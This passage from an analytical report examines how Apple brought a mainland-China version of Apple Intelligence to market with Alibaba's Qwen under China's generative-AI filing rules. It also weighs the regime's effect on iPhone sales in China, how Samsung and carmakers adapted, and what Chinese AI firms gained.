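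Then in August Reuters reported that Apple had trained its own large language model for the Chinese market, with support from Alibaba. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market*, which relayed the report, called this a break with Apple's earlier plan to rely on local models. It gave no details of Alibaba's support. Alibaba might have provided computing power, Chinese training data or help with the regulator's test questions, and how far the model is Apple's own depends on which of these it provided.

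Apple confirmed in its October announcement that the system in China uses models Apple built, which fits the first half of the Reuters report. The partnership with Alibaba that Apple described there concerns Qwen, so the claim that Alibaba helped train one of Apple's own models still rests on Reuters' sources.

### Servers, the filter and Baidu

The international version of Apple Intelligence sends some harder requests to Apple's own servers, but it is unclear whether the mainland version does too. TechNode reported that, according to code in a test version of iOS 27 from the summer, the phone would process requests itself without sending them to Apple or a local partner. That cannot be true of requests to Qwen, which go to Alibaba's cloud. The code may describe only Apple's own features, which would be consistent with 爱范儿's account of a mainland version without Apple servers.

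The same code refers to a required "security mechanism" from an unnamed Chinese company, and the phone would download and update this mechanism automatically. It is very likely a content filter. Chinese regulators expect a filed service to refuse forbidden questions, and a model that runs on the phone cannot depend on a filter on a server. Automatic updates would let the supplier add newly forbidden topics without waiting for a new version of iOS. Bloomberg's 2025 report points to Alibaba as the supplier, but Apple has not publicly confirmed this, and test code can change before release.

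Accounts of Baidu's role have varied more. In 2025 iTiger expected Baidu's technology to support both Siri and Visual Intelligence, and during the accidental launch in March 2026 a well-known leaker believed Baidu's chatbot model was running. By October the role had shrunk to mainly handling the part of Visual Intelligence that searches the web for similar images, according to 爱范儿, with Qwen handling text. Baidu would thus replace the Google image search that gave away the March version.

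### What mainland users do not get

The largest gap in the mainland version is Siri AI, the assistant that Apple presented in June 2026. It can read what is on the screen, draw on the user's messages and photos, and carry out tasks across several apps. The mainland Siri has the new look and can use Qwen but has none of these abilities. 凤凰网科技's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) adds that the separate Siri app is missing too. ChinaTechNews.com, citing Bloomberg, also lists Apple's image generator, Image Playground, and the newer version of Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, as missing. An older version of Genmoji is included.

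Chinese regulation does not explain all of this. Hüber noted that Siri AI was also unavailable in the European Union in November 2026. But an Apple support page shows that EU residents do have the redesigned Image Playground and advanced photo editing, so mainland users are behind Europeans as well as Americans. Apple has not said whether the features are missing because they need a new filing or because it has not yet adapted them for China.

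### Objections in Washington

American officials objected to the Alibaba deal well before anyone could use the product. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the White House and the House of Representatives' select committee on China had questioned Apple about it. Officials feared that Apple would help a Chinese company improve its AI, spread chatbots subject to Chinese censorship, and become more exposed to Beijing's demands for data. They also asked whether Apple was making legal commitments to Chinese regulators. Apple's executives could not answer most of the committee's questions, according to people who spoke to the newspaper. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised Apple for saying so little about the agreement.

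Neither company is known to have answered these objections publicly in detail. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military, a broader accusation that the company dismissed as nonsense.

Some of the product's terms are relevant to the objections. In August 2026 Apple published a guide for connecting Qwen to a Mac, then withdrew it in less than a day. According to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026), the guide stated that Alibaba may not train its models on what users submit. If the same term applies to iPhones, Alibaba gains customers and prestige from the deal but not the training data that might improve Qwen most directly. If Reuters is right about how Apple's model was trained, Alibaba gave Apple some technical help, which is the opposite of what Washington feared, though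 engineers at both companies may have learned from the work.

The worry about data is harder to dismiss. A ban on training does not stop Alibaba from holding users' requests, and it must hold at least some of them to show them in the Qwen app. Chinese authorities could demand those records. Apple's consent screen limits how many requests reach Alibaba but does not protect the ones that do. The worry about censorship was correct, because no company can file a public chatbot in China without filtering its answers.

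### Whose service did China approve?

China approved Apple's own service, which has a separate filing number from Alibaba's models and which Apple says runs on Apple's models. The CAC official's warning in 2024 had suggested that a foreign company would struggle to get its own model approved, and Apple did struggle for about two years. Apple also had a Chinese partner throughout the probable review period, so its success doesn't show that a foreign company could get approval alone.

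Apple's Shanghai company filed a version of Apple Intelligence made for the mainland, which uses Qwen instead of ChatGPT. Apple got its own service approved by leaving ChatGPT out, so the approval did not change OpenAI's position.

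## What has the regime cost foreign firms, and who has gained?

Apple is the easiest foreign company to check for losses because it had an AI product, wanted to sell it in mainland China and publishes its sales for the region. Those sales fell before Apple Intelligence existed anywhere and recovered without it. Several analysts held that the long wait for Apple Intelligence in mainland China reduced iPhone sales, and it may still have reduced them somewhat.

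### The case that missing AI hurt the iPhone

The claim dates from the winter of 2024–25, when Apple was losing ground in China. Counterpoint Research's *iPhone Sales Fall In China* put iPhone shipments there 18.2 percent lower in the last quarter of 2024 than a year earlier. Apple had 17.1 percent of the market that quarter, behind Huawei (18.1) and Xiaomi (17.2). For the whole of 2024, according to MacTrast (2025), Counterpoint had Apple's sales down 12.6 percent and its share down from 17.9 to 15.5 percent, in fourth place. Canalys, which also tracks phone shipments, reported a similar fall in share, from 19 percent at the end of 2023 to 15 percent a year later. Digital Trends, reporting the Canalys figures, said the absence of Apple Intelligence was probably to blame.

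In a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Herald, Counterpoint blamed the absence of Apple Intelligence only "partly" for the iPhone 16's mixed reception. PYMNTS's *iPhone’s AI Limits in China Fuel 5% Sales Dip* went further and blamed it for "much of" the decline. The 5 percent in the headline was a worldwide figure.

The timing casts doubt on the claim that Apple lost sales in China because it could not offer Apple Intelligence there. Apple's *FY24 Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* show sales in Greater China (the mainland, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan) falling from 72.6 to 67.0 billion US dollars in the financial year that ended in September 2024. The finished version of Apple Intelligence had not been released in any country by then. Apple did face new competition from Huawei, which released a premium phone with a Chinese-made processor in August 2023. Fortune (2025), citing the research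 firm IDC, reported that Huawei's share of the Chinese smartphone market rose from 11.1 to 15.3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2024, while Apple's fell from 16.1 to 15.6 percent.

The lack of Apple Intelligence in China could have hurt Apple's sales there from October 2024, when the feature launched in the United States. Apple's revenue in Greater China fell 11 percent in the following three months, to 18.5 billion dollars. One analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) attributed roughly half of the fall to changes in the stock of phones held by sellers. If that is right, all other causes, including competition from Huawei and Xiaomi and the missing AI features, account for a little over 1 billion dollars of the fall. This was less than 1 percent of Apple's worldwide revenue in the quarter.

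### The recovery came first

The same analyst expected growth in China to return to double digits from the June quarter of 2025 "as Apple Intelligence rolls out". Apple Intelligence did not launch there, and Apple's sales in the region slipped again, to about 64.4 billion dollars for the financial year that ended in September 2025. Sales then rose sharply, although Apple Intelligence was still unavailable there.

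| Quarter | Greater China revenue (billion US dollars) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 25.5 | +38% |
| January–March 2026 | 20.5 | +28% |
| April–June 2026 | 18.8 | +22% |
| July–September 2026 | 17.5 | +21% |

The first row comes from Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), a filing with the US markets regulator, gives the April–June figure and the nine-month total used to calculate the January–March figure. The last row comes from Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026), which reports the results Apple published on 2 November.

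The latest quarter was weaker than it first looks. Revenue fell short of the 18.75 billion dollars analysts had expected, and growth was the slowest in a year, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026). Ma and Wang (2026), in *Apple’s China revenue jumps 21% to record high*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, had called the growth rate a quarterly record. The table shows that it was not, and he was probably referring to revenue for a September quarter.

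New models explain little of the 21 percent increase. The quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 Pro sales, and the folding iPhone Duo did not go on sale until October. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) estimates that Apple's phone shipments in China fell 4.3 percent. A later IDC release, reported in 金融界's *IDC：存储涨价抑制需求* (2026), attributed the fall to Apple having fewer models this year. The extra revenue must therefore have come largely from higher phone prices and other products. Ternus named the Mac as well as the iPhone. A stronger renminbi also raised the dollar value of Chinese sales in the first nine months of the financial year, according to Apple.

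China introduced a national subsidy for phone purchases in January 2025. It may have helped iPhone sales, but it covered only phones priced at 6,000 yuan or less. Apple attributes the worldwide growth in iPhone sales mainly to its Pro models, which normally cost more.

Most of Apple's rivals had a much worse quarter. Memory chips had become so expensive that phone makers raised prices, and the Chinese market shrank by 15.4 percent on IDC's preliminary count. Telecompaper's *China smartphone shipments plunge to lowest Q3 level since 2013* reports that Omdia put the fall at 12 percent. Apple shrank less than the market, so its share rose from 15.8 to 17.8 percent. Huawei grew 17.3 percent and took 21.1 percent of the market, which IDC attributed to its range of designs and modest price rises. Shipments from Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Honor each fell by between 17 and 25 percent.

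Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo all had generative AI on their phones by then. Yet Xiaomi's shipments fell by a fifth while Apple's fell by a twentieth, which suggests that AI features did not determine which phones people bought.

Early iPhone 18 Pro sales suggest the same thing. Ma and Wang cite Counterpoint figures showing that in their first three weeks on sale, the Pro models sold 29 percent better in China than their predecessors had. Sales fell in the United States, where Apple Intelligence had been available for two years. Counterpoint attributed the rise in China to better early supply and more expensive Chinese flagships, and the fall in the United States to higher iPhone prices.

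None of this proves that the delay cost Apple nothing. Apple might have grown faster with AI, and the billion-dollar shortfall against forecasts is consistent with that. Some buyers may also have chosen an iPhone because they expected the features to arrive, as Apple had told iPhone 16 customers they would. The public release won't quickly show whether the delay hurt sales, because it falls in the same quarter as the first sales of the Duo, which Apple cannot make fast enough to meet demand.

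Apple also had to pay for a separate mainland version, and it has not published what that cost.

### How Samsung and the carmakers adapted

Samsung was selling phones with generative AI in China before Apple had announced its own. When Samsung launched the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, it used Google's models for several of the phone's AI features outside China, and Baidu's Ernie model in mainland China for tasks including call translation and text summaries.

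Caixin reported that Samsung's own service, Galaxy AI, was cleared in July 2026 alongside Apple Intelligence. Although the filing is in Samsung's name, Chinese partners may still supply some of the models behind the service.

Samsung's early start suggests that Apple's own design caused part of its delay. A phone maker could offer AI in China in 2024 if it passed requests to a Chinese company's filed model. Apple wanted its own models to run on the phone, and the CAC did not clear any service of that kind until July 2026.

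It also suggests that AI features do little for sales by themselves. Samsung isn't among the six largest brands in China, and all the other brands combined had 3.5 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2026. Its best position is in folding phones, where it ranks second with 8 percent, or about 140,000 phones in the quarter. IDC credits the wide shape of the new model.

Carmakers have followed Samsung's approach. Tesla's cars in the United States use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2025 Tesla's Chinese terms of use listed two local models for its voice assistant, ByteDance's Doubao for commands such as setting the navigation and DeepSeek for conversation. Both run through ByteDance's cloud service. BMW announced in March 2025 that the new generation of cars it builds in China would use Alibaba's Qwen, and it added DeepSeek a month later. Outside China, its assistant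 uses Amazon's Alexa technology.

A carmaker that calls a filed model directly can use the lighter registration procedure. This limits its choice of supplier, which matters less to a company that earns its money from cars. In these cases the Western model developer, xAI or Amazon, loses the business to ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

| Company | AI supplier abroad | AI supplier in mainland China | Route through the rules |
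|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple, with ChatGPT | Apple, with Alibaba's Qwen | Apple's Shanghai company filed |
| Samsung | Samsung and Google | Baidu from 2024; current mix unclear | Samsung's service filed in July 2026 |
| Tesla | xAI | ByteDance and DeepSeek | Registration possible if it calls filed models |
| BMW | Amazon | Alibaba and DeepSeek | Registration possible if it calls filed models |

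### What Chinese AI companies gained

In the summer of 2024, within days of OpenAI's memos about the API block, several Chinese rivals offered to help its customers switch. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, advertised a "special migration" programme with 150 million free tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Baidu offered new customers 50 million tokens on its Ernie 3.5 model, and Alibaba's cloud division offered free tokens and help with the move.

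These offers are a poor measure of what the companies gained, because free tokens cost the supplier money and developers could leave once the tokens ran out. The customers were looking for a new supplier because of OpenAI's block, not the filing regime. The block also affected businesses that used the API only for internal work, which the Interim Measures exempt.

The regime steered developers of public chatbots towards filed Chinese models, because using one spared them a full filing of their own. This gave companies that had filed early, including Baidu and Alibaba, an advantage over new Chinese start-ups as well as foreign firms.

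Chinese consumer assistants have gained many users in a market without ChatGPT. In September 2025, the Chinese research firm QuestMobile put Doubao at about 172 million monthly users and DeepSeek at about 145 million. Protection from ChatGPT surely helped them find users, but it can't explain why some grew larger than others. Baidu had a famous search engine and one of the first filed chatbots, yet newer products overtook its chatbot.

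Alibaba benefits from the Apple deal mainly through distribution. The amount of any payment between the companies is not publicly known. The deal puts Qwen on phones whose owners tend to have money to spend, and anyone who signs in with a Qwen account becomes a user Alibaba can identify. But Qwen is optional, and any estimate of the deal's worth to Alibaba is mostly guesswork until the public release shows how many people turn it on.

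### Content control, protection or American withdrawal

People disagree about what the regime is for. One view is that it exists to control content, and that a company of any nationality can comply by making its service refuse what the authorities want refused. The tests concern what a model answers, and they apply to Chinese developers too. The best evidence for this view is the approvals of July 2026. MLex described Apple's and Samsung's services as cleared "alongside those of their Chinese rivals", and the Chinese phone makers' on-device services had waited for the same decision. A regulator that wanted to favour Huawei could have cleared its service in 2025 and left Apple waiting.

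Apple and Samsung sell phones. Neither competes with Alibaba or Baidu to sell access to models, and each gave a Chinese AI company a place in its product. Their approval shows that a foreign device maker can pass, but it is much weaker evidence of how officials would treat a foreign company whose main product competes with Qwen. No such company is known to have completed the filing.

Those who regard the regime as industrial protection can cite the Measures. Article 3 gives development the same weight as security, and Article 1 lists China's law on scientific and technological progress among the legal bases. Wang Liming, a prominent Chinese legal scholar, has argued that the greatest danger for China is falling behind technologically. The CAC official's 2024 warning to foreign companies without a Chinese partner and the easier procedure for apps built on a filed model also fit this reading.

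The regime protects Chinese model developers in practice, but the evidence that officials designed it to do so is weaker. Officials could want to develop Chinese AI without planning to exclude foreigners. The clearest effect of the development goal was lighter rules for everyone. Between the draft and the final text, the agencies exempted research and internal use and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced unlawful content. If protection were the main aim, a limit on foreign ownership of generative AI companies would have been simpler, but the Measures contain none.

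The third view is that American companies' own withdrawal matters more than anything in the Measures. The best evidence for it is that OpenAI excluded China before the Measures existed and that Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers even outside China. But Chinese censorship may have been part of OpenAI's reason, and Apple spent two years trying to offer its AI in China.

How much the withdrawal matters depends on the product. OpenAI's refusal to offer ChatGPT in China and the lack of a filing would each be enough to keep it out, so dividing the lost revenue between them makes little sense. When a Chinese company wants an API only for its own staff, the main legal obstacle is the supplier's restriction. The clearest cost of the regime itself is the delay to Apple Intelligence, though Apple's choice of design and perhaps the trade dispute added to that delay. The iPhone's losses in 2024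 came mostly from ordinary competition, above all from Huawei. US policy also played a part, since sanctions had earlier cut Huawei off from advanced chips and left Apple with less competition in expensive phones until Huawei found a Chinese replacement.
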